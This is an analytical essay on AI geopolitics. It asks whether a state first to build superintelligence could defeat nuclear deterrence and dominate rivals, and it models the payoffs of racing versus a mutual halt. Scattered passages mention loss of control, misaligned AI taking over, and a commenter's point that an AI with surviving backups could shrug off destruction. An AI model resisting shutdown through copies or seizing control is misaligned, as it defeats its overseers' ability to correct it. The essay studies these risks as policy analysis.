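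With cheaper hardware, the leader could launch a dense network of radar satellites to spot mobile launchers and the faint wakes of submarines. Lasers in orbit might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space would target the missiles that survived a first strike. Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to need much smaller warheads, which could reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

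These measures support each other. In the calculation above, a strike with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher does as well as one with a 99.9% chance if missile defence stops 90% of the surviving missiles. Fearon treats the strike and the defence mostly as separate problems, which leaves a gap in his argument. But submarines can undo the gain. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the strike missed one fully loaded submarine, a 90% defence would let about 20 warheads through.

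In the same interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave reasons for expecting submarines to stay hidden. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. Their owners could also broadcast recorded engine noise from decoys, jam signals, and interfere with sensors near their coasts. Still, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, so submarines might again be trackable for a time. Lalwani said that a fast takeoff could change the calculation, but she doubted that a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

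An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, takes superintelligence more seriously than Fearon does but still concludes that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent. China has its own AI industry, which it could use to improve its forces and help its leaders resist manipulation. Even partial doubt about whether a first strike would succeed would give China time to make the next one harder. Russia, which can barely compete in AI, could hold out for a while and then fall too far behind, and small nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. The essay also considers a slower strategy, in which the leading country makes a series of demands that each seem too small to justify nuclear war. This is dangerous because nobody can predict which demand a frightened government will refuse.

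Neither Pimpale nor the essay solves the problem of testing. Pimpale's list also leaves out weapons a rival has smuggled into the attacker's country, which satellites and interceptors would not stop. A lead in AI could therefore make a rival's deterrent look much less safe without giving the leading state enough confidence to attack.

### Sudden leaps and slow factories

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions that must hold for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. First, its military capability must improve extremely fast. If it improved gradually, other states could pursue their own projects and keep rough parity, or use force or threats to stop the leader's project before it finished. Second, superintelligence must defeat existing deterrents, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.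 Katzke and Futerman accept both conditions for the sake of argument, to show that a race would then endanger the states in it.

The two conditions are hard to meet together. The most developed plans for defeating a nuclear deterrent rely on huge numbers of satellites, interceptors and drones, which would take years to build in view of the rival. The Trump administration estimated three years for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that estimate generous. The same essay estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at launch. Hacking and persuasion need far less construction, but it is much less clear that they could disable an arsenal for long.

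The tenfold speed-up in the previous section, which turned a six-month lead into five years of progress, applied to AI research. Suppose the leader's AI designs a working missile defence that takes three years to build, and the trailing state's AI reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has completed only a sixth of the construction, and its rival can start on countermeasures with equally good AI. If the leader could build the system in three months, it would finish before its rival caught up. The military value of a lead therefore depends on its length relative to construction time, and a recursion that speeds up only software does little to shorten construction.

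Slow construction hurts the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If an adversary's AI found a way to track such submarines, their owner could not replace them quickly and would at first have to rely on cheaper measures such as decoys, changed patrol routes and better isolated communications.

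An army also needs time to learn to use new weapons. Before a drone swarm design has any military use, people must set up factories, decide which units and budgets lose out, train crews and make thousands of smaller decisions. Fearon thinks AI would do little to settle the conflicts of interest behind those decisions. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, assumes that advanced AI would need more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe drew a similar lesson in 2023 from earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took a long time to change the military balance. Superintelligence could shorten these delays if it ran robot factories and commanded robot forces, but the leading state would first have to build the robots.

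### Outgrowing a rival without fighting it

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger, although Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect it to speed up much.

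In its simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so output would reach infinity by a fixed date, like AI capability in the previous section's table. If two blocs that do not trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, the larger produces 86% of the total once 90% of its time to infinity has passed, and 98% once 99% has passed.

In the model, countries that trade grow together, so the largest trading bloc has the advantage, rather than the largest country. The United States has about a quarter of world output and would fall behind if the other three quarters traded among themselves. It would need more than half to cut the others off without falling behind. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise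 eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. AI would be worth most where it could direct workers and machines, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI might help a German factory make better robots, which others in Germany could then take apart and copy. American companies would compete for this business, so to prevent copying, Washington would have to ban sales that made the United States richer and risk losing customers to Chinese firms. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. In the most likely version, the United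 States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would nearly stop once AI did the research, so even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong trade embargo. Such secrecy would protect research better than products, since customers could still study what they bought.

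Wealth alone gives limited power over a nuclear state. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours, and the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. A ratio of 100 to 1 might be different. If both states spent the same share of output on the contest, the leader could spend ten dollars to neutralise each dollar's worth of its rival's missiles and still have most of its budget left. Economic growth could therefore pay for the military projects that Pimpale describes, even without the cost savings he describes. But the trailing state would see its economy falling behind for years, and could act while it still had a working deterrent.

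### Why the first developer may not end up dominant

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at all cognitive work, may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think the advantage probably depends on how far its AI is ahead of its rivals'. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, AI at level 30 might dominate a rival stuck at level 15, but nobody has shown that any level is enough to dominate a rival one level below.

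Keeping a gap of that size would be difficult. Returns to more computing power and data may diminish, which would make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to push it forward. A trailing state could also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A state that could not catch up might sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

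An intelligence explosion might open a large gap before any of this happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast development also raises the risk of losing control of the system, and with it the advantage. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's condition, because a leap too sudden for rivals to respond to would also give the builders the least time to make their system safe. Nuclear deterrence might not restrain a system that its builders no longer controlled. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observed that an AI with surviving copies or backups could accept destruction that no government would risk.

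Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these considerations is conclusive. Better security, perhaps with AI's help, could stop theft, and states might not dare to attack a nuclear power's data centres. They therefore lower the payoff from racing alone only from 4 to 3 on their scale, the same as for mutual restraint. These numbers are judgements rather than measurements, but under them a state gains nothing by cheating, so the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

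The same paper warns that AI could still weaken nuclear deterrence. Autonomous weapons might attack command systems, AI-based intelligence might locate missiles and submarines, and faster military decisions would leave less time to correct mistakes. The leading state could cause this instability without ever being able to disarm its rival. As Mueller stresses, a state may attack because it believes its rival is about to become able to disarm it, whether or not that belief is true.

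A lead could also bring gains well short of dominance. Fearon thinks AI could help its first users take or hold territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China were first to use AI to improve its targeting, it could disable American forces more easily at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attacking troops would have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Until then, a lead of a year or two might decide who controls a disputed island, which would be worth competing for even if neither government could dominate the other.

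## Why would a leading state that holds this belief refuse to halt?

A government can act on the belief in a decisive advantage even if nuclear deterrence would in fact survive. Suppose the leading state is convinced that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate all others, and that it will probably be first. If its rival offers a halt with inspections, under which neither side could gain a decisive advantage, whether the leader accepts depends on why it was racing.

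### Hope of winning and fear of losing

The leader may want what winning would bring. The value of winning, *V*, includes safety from attack and a world order on the leader's terms. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay that criticises such hopes, quotes a plan in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly, isolates its worst adversaries, and then offers them the benefits of AI if they give up competing. The plan's best outcome is an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *V* also includes money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain.

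The leader may instead be racing only because it fears *L*, the loss it would suffer if its rival dominated it. In an open race the motive makes little difference, since hope and fear both push the leader to go faster. But a reliable mutual halt removes the threat of being dominated as well as the chance to dominate, so a government that acts only out of fear gets what it wanted without racing.

A state that fears losing control of superintelligence can still refuse to halt if it can't rely on its rivals to halt too. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build, despite the risk to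 humanity. But if inspections cut China's chance of building in secret to 5%, the United States would do better to stop.

### When the leader prefers an open race

Let a mutual halt be worth zero to the leader. In an open race it wins with chance *p* and loses with chance 1 − *p*. The winner, whichever state it is, loses control of its system with chance *d*, and the leader then suffers the catastrophe, *D*. So the leader prefers an open race to a mutual halt when

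(1 − *d*) × [*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*] > *dD*.

In this model, the more the leader fears domination, the more attractive a mutual halt becomes, because *L* has a minus sign in front of it. The leader would refuse a halt that it expected the other side to keep only if it valued winning.

If winning is as good as losing is bad (*V* = *L*), the leader refuses when

*d* < (2*p* − 1)*V* / [(2*p* − 1)*V* + *D*].

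Suppose *V* and *L* are both 1 and *D* is 9, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the two states are equally likely to win (*p* = 0.5), the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out. Only the risk of catastrophe remains, so the leader prefers the halt. At *p* = 0.8, it refuses if *d* is below 6.25%, and at *p* = 0.95, it refuses if *d* is below about 9%.

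The leader might also agree to halt and then cheat. If a state that continues alone is certain to win, cheating is better for the leader than halting when (1 − *d*)*V* > *dD*, which with these numbers means when *d* is below 10%. The size of the lead doesn't matter, because the other side has stopped. The table gives the leader's payoffs at *p* = 0.8, compared with zero for a mutual halt.

| Chance of losing control | Open race | Leader continues alone | Leader halts alone | Game |
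|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.50 | −1.40 | Deadlock |
| 8% | −0.17 | 0.20 | −1.64 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −0.84 | −0.50 | −2.20 | Stag hunt |

A leader with an 80% chance of winning refuses any halt while *d* is below 6.25%. Between 6.25% and 10%, it wants an agreement to halt but would gain by breaking it. Above 10%, it would keep the agreement as long as it was confident that its rival would too.

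Deadlock requires both a lead and a belief in dominance. At parity, a government that fully believes in a decisive advantage is tempted to cheat when *d* is below 10%, but it still prefers a mutual halt to an open race. A government with an 80% chance of winning also hardly ever refuses to halt if it expects much less from victory. If *V* and *L* were a tenth as large, it would refuse only when *d* was below about 0.7%.

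The result also depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the prize. The next table gives the value of *d* below which the leader refuses a mutual halt, still with *V* = *L* = 1.

| Leader's chance of winning | *D* = 1 | *D* = 9 | *D* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never refuses | never refuses | never refuses |
| 80% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 47% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Either state gains by cheating below | 50% | 10% | 1% |

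The last row matches the thresholds in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. The post starts from two equally matched states and finds that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of losing control is low and a stag hunt when it is high. The switch comes at a 10% risk if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. As in the model above, the switching point does not depend on who is ahead or on how bad losing would be.

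The post is mainly a reply to people who say each side must race because the other will. One of them, Hunter Ash, had claimed that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. That would be true if catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good. The post adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Its main argument, though, assumes equally matched states, so neither can prefer racing to a mutual halt. The deadlock appears only in a concession in the notes that a state with better odds of winning may prefer to race if the risk is low enough. The United States has those better odds, so the notes describe its position better than the headline does.

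*V* and *L* need not be equal. If the leader thinks domination by its rival would be four times as bad as winning would be good, an 80% chance of winning is not enough to justify a race even with perfectly safe AI, because the expected gain (0.8 × 1) only equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). If it thinks winning would be twice as good as losing would be bad, it refuses to halt even at parity when *d* is below about 5%. People who describe victory as a permanent golden age and defeat as something the country could survive are in effect arguing for the second case.

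### Why the leader is reluctant to wait

A leader unsure about the risk could learn more by waiting a year, but it may be reluctant to wait if it expects its lead to shrink. In a policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task now is to avoid squandering it. The Decoder (2026) reported that the paper appeared on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China, and summarized its pitch to Washington as a chance to lock in a lasting advantage through 2028 by closing loopholes now.

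In the example above, an open race at *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 5% is worth 0.12 to the leader. Suppose it pauses for a year to make its AI safer, and its chance of winning falls to 60%. The race would then be worth as much as before only if the year of safety research had cut *d* below 0.9%, removing more than four-fifths of the risk. If the lead disappeared completely, a race would be worth nothing to the leader even with perfectly safe AI. But if its chance of winning stayed at 80%, any reduction in *d* would make the wait worthwhile. A leader that fears losing its lead may therefore refuse even a short halt unless the agreement also freezes whatever would let its rival catch up.

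Restraint is also harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive soon. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two equal states that repeatedly choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each state earns ordinary returns from AI. Suppose a state that accelerates alone gains 2 on average, net of the added risk, if AGI arrives in that round, and loses 0.5 in ordinary returns if it does not. If the chance of arrival is 10%, the expected gain is 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.45, so the state keeps to the normal pace. If the chance is 30%, the expected gain is 0.6 and the expected loss is 0.35, so the state accelerates.

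These numbers are again only an illustration, and the result reverses if the added risk is greater than the benefit of arriving first. In that case, both states have a stronger reason for restraint when AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues assume that the rivals are equal and that one of them will build AGI, so their model has no leader and no true halt. Their result still helps explain why a government that expects superintelligence within two years may be harder to bargain with than one that expects it in twenty.

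A shrinking lead can also be a reason to negotiate early. A leader that expects its rival to catch up in two years will want a mutual halt by then, and it can probably get better terms while it is still ahead. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recommends waiting instead. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on its spread. By that point *p* would be close to 1, so the leader would have the least reason to accept a halt and could set the terms of the settlement.

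### What else follows from the belief

Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that makes a race attractive also makes it extremely dangerous, even for the winner. The dangers they describe are war, loss of control and concentrated power at home.

War could break out before any state built superintelligence. If China believed that American superintelligence would end its independence, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded, with hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and it might gamble that the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack and reject each one. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, but it would need data centres and power supplies that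 are hard to hide. China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and would leave no time for safety.

Even a small risk of war can change the leader's decision. In the example with *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 5%, a 1.3% chance that the race led to war would cancel the leader's whole expected gain if the war would be as bad as losing control.

The belief also affects the risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, but they point out that a system able to overwhelm every military and every rival AI would be just as dangerous to the state that built it if that state could not control it. A leader who expects a more powerful system, and so a larger *V*, must therefore also accept a larger *D*. Very sudden progress makes losing control more likely, and competition adds to the risk by drawing people and money away from safety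 research.

The last danger is to the leader's own political system. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the company, project head or security officials who controlled it could also overpower everyone else in the country, making a coup much easier. A race would increase this danger because the work would be fast and secret, with no public debate. Katzke and Futerman make this argument to Americans who want to win in order to protect liberal democracy. If a government halved its estimate of *V* for this reason and left *L* unchanged, at *p* = 0.8 it would refuse a halt only when *d* was below about 2%, instead of 6.25%.

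This argument is weaker if the people who would control the AI also make the decision. A president or the head of a laboratory might see concentrated power as one of the benefits of winning. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* wrote that, for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. The post's author doubted that government officials think this way but said that heads of laboratories very well might.

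Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to hold back too, so even very imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence.

This conclusion rests partly on defensive realism, a theory in which states act above all to survive and do not seek expansion for its own sake. Such a state places little or no value on the prize, so the inequality above never favours an open race. The argument is therefore very strong against people who say that the United States must race only because China might win. For a government that wants to dominate, the three dangers still count, but whether they are enough depends on how large that government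 thinks they are.

### Why the likely winner might still prefer not to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the interests even of the state most likely to win. They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI with the wrong goals could take over, or someone could misuse AI that obeys. A rival could start a war to prevent its own defeat. A series of disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI.

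Technical work on making AI follow its builders' intentions directly addresses only the first of these, and any of them could happen long after a state had won the race. A high chance of winning therefore gives little protection. If each of the five had only a 2% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 9.6%. In the example above, a leader with a 95% chance of winning would refuse a halt only if the risk were lower than this. The 2% is an illustration, and the risks are not fully independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that solving one could make another more likely, since AI that reliably obeys is also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

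Because of these risks, they halve the payoff each side gets from a mutual race, from 2 to 1, while a mutual halt stays at 3. They say only the order of the numbers matters. They treat the two states as equals in their tables, so the claim about the likely winner depends on the risks being large for whichever state is ahead. Root (2026) reaches a compatible result using a different game in another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, but adding risks to humanity as a whole could create conditions for cooperation.

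Proponents of racing reply that China will race whatever the United States does. If that were certain, most of the dangers would exist anyway, and the United States would add little risk by racing too while improving its chance of avoiding domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this situation is unrealistic, because no state is certain to race and each becomes more likely to do so if it sees the other racing. They do not say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. In the model above, the leader always prefers to continue if its rival continues, so the reply is a good argument against halting alone, but not against a halt that both sides would keep.

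The speed at which companies and governments are developing superintelligence shows that they believe racing is good for them, but they could all be wrong. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can do the same, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

### Spending a lead on safety

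Many people who want to race accept that superintelligence is dangerous, and they see a lead as the best protection. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a country two months ahead would have to rush through an intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, while one two years ahead could use part of its lead to stop for six months at a critical moment, or devote much of its computing power to controlling its AI. Amodei's proposal to pace development is based on the same idea.

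Using some of its lead to reduce *d* can make an open race more attractive to the leader. Suppose that in the example it cuts *d* from 5% to 2% this way, and its chance of winning falls from 80% to 70%. The value of racing rises from 0.12 to 0.21. If it uses the whole lead to cut *d* to 1%, its chance of winning falls to 50% and the race is worth less than a mutual halt. A leader would therefore want to use only part of its lead, and the more it expected to gain by doing so, the less interest it would have in a treaty.

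The exchange might be much worse than this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its abilities stay within the range its developers know how to handle. Tests can warn developers that they are about to leave this range, but the warning helps only if they can then stop, and a state that fears losing its lead may be unable to. Faster development also leaves less time for research. At twice the speed, each generation of AI is available for safety work for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it.

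Racers can answer that a halt would also delay safety research, because safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this, but they doubt that better models would do much to solve social problems such as keeping AI away from malicious users, passing laws or reaching a political agreement with China. Solving these problems takes time, and a race leaves less of it.

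A leading state could adopt some safety measures and keep almost all of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the main American bills, which would require the biggest companies to publish such things as the rules their models follow. The decision is harder if tests show that the next model is unsafe and the fix would take longer than the lead lasts. The leader would then have to accept a dangerous system or let its rival go first.

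Supporters of racing often add that a careless rival would be more likely to lose control, so the more careful state should get there first. In the example, suppose the leader's risk of losing control is 2% and its chance of winning is 80%. An open race is worth 0.41 to the leader if the rival's risk is also 2%, but slightly less than a mutual halt if the rival's risk is 30%. A reckless rival gives the leader a good reason not to stop alone, but it also makes an agreement for both to stop more valuable.

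### Could the leader trust a halt?

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty is that cheating would be too rewarding. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, a state that broke the agreement could have threatened the other with total defeat. *Situational Awareness* compares a halt to going down to zero, because a few months of secret progress could be decisive. Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the related point that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked, but a country that has given up superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with.

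This matters even when the leader would rather halt than cheat. In the example with *p* = 0.8, a leader that sees an 11% risk of losing control should halt only if it is at least 93% confident that its rival will too. At a 15% risk it needs 73% confidence, and at 30% only 36%. So the 10% threshold in the LessWrong post is enough for an agreement only if inspections are almost perfect, and verification is the hard part, according to the post. These figures are calculated as if a cheating rival were certain to win, so they probably overstate the difficulty. A secret project would have to avoid attention and might be slow enough for the leader to restart and overtake it.

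Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work well enough. Building superintelligence currently requires huge data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks. If a state kept its largest training centres separate from its military's computers, inspectors could check compliance without learning much about its armed forces. But Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make cheating easier to hide. If AI is already speeding up research into algorithms, a halt that limited only large training runs would become harder to check each year.

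Inspections cannot end a deadlock, but new evidence about the danger might. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, without very strong evidence of danger, both countries would have a considerable incentive to continue. In the example, evidence that raised the leader's estimate of *d* from 5% to 15% would turn a deadlock into a stag hunt, even if the leader's lead and belief in dominance did not change.

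## Does fear of domination make the trailing state more eager for a halt?

The trailing state seems easier to persuade, because it will probably lose an open race and should gain from a halt that leaves neither side dominant. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a 2026 proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, argues that one reason to expect Beijing to agree is that China is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie.

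That reasoning assumes that states would comply with the halt. If a trailing state stops work while the leader secretly continues, it gives up any chance it had of winning, and the more it fears domination, the worse that mistake would be. Fear could therefore make a trailing state keen to sign a treaty if it trusts the leader to comply, but determined to refuse if it doesn't.

### When a halt beats an open race

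The quantities from the leader's calculation also describe the trailing state's choice, if *V*, *L* and *D* now stand for the stakes as the trailing state sees them. Unless the winner loses control of its system, the trailing state gains *V* with chance 1 − *p* or loses *L* with chance *p*. An open race is therefore worth

(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*] − *dD*.

Under a halt, the leader still reaches dominance with chance *c*, either by cheating or by restarting faster than its rival after the agreement collapses. A leader that breaks a halt runs the same risk *d* as one that races, so the trailing state loses *L* if the leader keeps control of its system and *D* if it does not. If the halt holds, the trailing state pays only *h*, the cost of staying in second place. The halt is worth

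−*c* × [(1 − *d*)*L* + *dD*] − (1 − *c*)*h*.

The trailing state prefers the halt when it is worth more than the race, which means when

(1 − *d*)(*p* − *c*)*L* + (1 − *c*)(*dD* − *h*) − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*V* > 0.

Fear of domination, *L*, appears only in the first term, multiplied by *p* − *c*. This difference is positive if domination is less likely under a halt than in a race, in which case more fear strengthens the case for a halt; if domination is more likely under a halt, more fear weakens the case. The middle term compares the catastrophe that a lasting halt avoids with the loss from finishing second, and the last term is the chance of victory that the trailing state gives up.

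Like the leader's calculation, this model is only an illustration. It leaves out the possibility that the trailing state itself cheats, which would make a halt more attractive to that state and less attractive to the leader.

Suppose *V* is 1, *D* is 9, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the risk of losing control is 2%, and the trailing state loses 0.1 if it comes second. The table gives the value of a halt minus the value of an open race.

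| Chance that the leader dominates despite a halt (*c*) | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.67 | +2.24 | +7.72 |
| 30% | +0.35 | +1.33 | +4.76 |
| 60% | +0.03 | +0.42 | +1.80 |
| 80% | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 90% | −0.29 | −0.48 | −1.17 |

At *c* = 30%, tripling the fear of domination raises the advantage of a halt from 0.35 to 1.33. At *c* = 90%, the same increase lowers it from −0.29 to −0.48, so a more fearful government opposes the halt more strongly. At 80%, fear makes no difference because the halt and the race are equally likely to end in domination.

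A halt could make domination more likely than a race would. In a race, the trailing state has a 20% chance of getting to superintelligence first, and it loses that chance if it stops while the leader continues. A government that was nearly sure the leader would cheat could therefore reasonably put *c* above *p*.

In this example, the trailing state accepts a halt if it thinks *c* is below 63% when *L* is 1, and below 74% when *L* is 3. As *L* grows, the limit approaches 80% but never passes it. A state that fears domination more will therefore accept a somewhat less reliable treaty. The risk of losing control can raise the limit further. If the trailing state put that risk above 11%, it would accept some halts that made domination slightly more likely, because it would fear the superintelligence more than the rival.

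### A promise the leader cannot easily make

The trailing state's answer depends mainly on *c*, and the leader can't lower *c* just by promising to behave. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon gave the standard account in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", which asks why states fight when a peaceful settlement on the same terms would spare both of them the damage of war. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to honour today's settlement once it is strong enough to demand a better one. The declining state knows this and may fight before it grows weaker.

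A made-up example shows how the problem arises. Two states must divide an asset that yields 0.1 a year for ten years. Either can fight for all of it, but each side loses 0.1 if they do. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war today, so war is worth 0.4 to it. Next year its chance will fall to 10%, war will be worth less than nothing to it, and it will have to take whatever the rising state offers. Even if the rising state gave it the whole yield of the first year, peace would bring it only 0.1, so it fights now. Both states would have done better with a permanent split of 45 to 55, but the declining state could not trust the rising state to keep to it.

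If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, it could safely wait. A war next year would still be worth 0.305, and with the first year's yield a peaceful deal could give it 0.405, just above the value of fighting at once. Robert Powell generalised the point in later work such as "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). In his account, bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift by a large amount compared with what peace saves, while slower shifts leave room for a series of small concessions.

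Anyone who expects a decisive strategic advantage from AI expects a very large and sudden shift of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a settlement once American victory was certain, described in the previous section, has this problem. By then nobody could stop the United States from using its power, so Beijing would have good reason to give little weight to a promise not to use it, and a reason to act before it had to rely on such a promise.

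A leading state can more credibly promise to halt than to treat the trailing state well once it has a decisive advantage. It can commit to a halt before it gains that advantage, while the trailing state can still check compliance and respond to violations. But a leader that stops just short of self-improving AI keeps its chips, staff and unreleased models, and can resume whenever its government changes its mind.

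The government could also change. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises the 2026 slowdown plan partly for treating the United States as if one president could bind the country for a decade. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts can rule on property and constitutional claims. A court, a company or a successor could undo a president's sincere promise. For the trailing state, *c* includes these risks as well as deliberate cheating.

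### Catching up, or not believing in the threat

A trailing state that doubts the leader's promise can keep racing. The appeal of racing depends on the state's chance of winning, which governments may overestimate. In the example with *c* = 30% and *L* = 1, the state turns down the halt if it thinks its chance of winning is above 38% instead of 20%. With *L* = 3, it still accepts the halt at a 40% chance. So a state that expects to catch up soon has less reason to accept a halt, unless it is very afraid of losing.

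The trailing state might also try to benefit from being second. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China would let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and rely on being better at putting the technology to use. Attacking American laboratories or agreeing to a strict halt would then harm China's own source of progress. The strategy makes sense if the first state to build AGI gains little in the months before others copy it. It would be disastrous if those months were enough to make dominance permanent, and the follower may not learn which is the case until it is too late.

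In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect no major power to reach important milestones long before the others, and think uncertainty about any lead would discourage dramatic moves. A government that shared this view would see little danger in being second. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control and use AGI built by an American company. Such doubt would somewhat ease the trailing state's fear of domination, but not its fear of accidents.

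A government that dismisses the threat of domination would still accept the treaty, purely as a safety measure, if it believed in a 2% risk of catastrophe. When it thinks victory and defeat matter only a tenth as much as in the example (*V* = *L* = 0.1), the halt beats the race by 0.09 at *c* = 30%. If it also thinks the risk of losing control is zero, the balance falls to −0.04, because it would be accepting second place to avoid dangers it does not believe in. A trailing state that hears about domination but not about loss of control may therefore be a poor partner for a halt, whether or not it believes the claim.

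### Making second place survivable

The trailing state can also reduce *L* itself by limiting what a stronger rival could do to it. Its main tool is its nuclear arsenal, which it could protect with the countermeasures Fearon lists. Some of these are dangerous. For example, in an emergency a state could program its missiles in advance so that they needed no further contact with headquarters. This would protect them from hacking but also make them harder to call back.

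In the model, a more secure arsenal lowers *L*. If *L* falls from 3 to 1, a trailing state's gain from a halt drops from 1.33 to 0.35 under a treaty with *c* = 30%. Under a treaty with *c* = 90%, the state opposes a halt slightly less, because being cheated would hurt it less. Strong deterrence may thus make a trailing state less eager for an agreement but more tolerant of a treaty's flaws.

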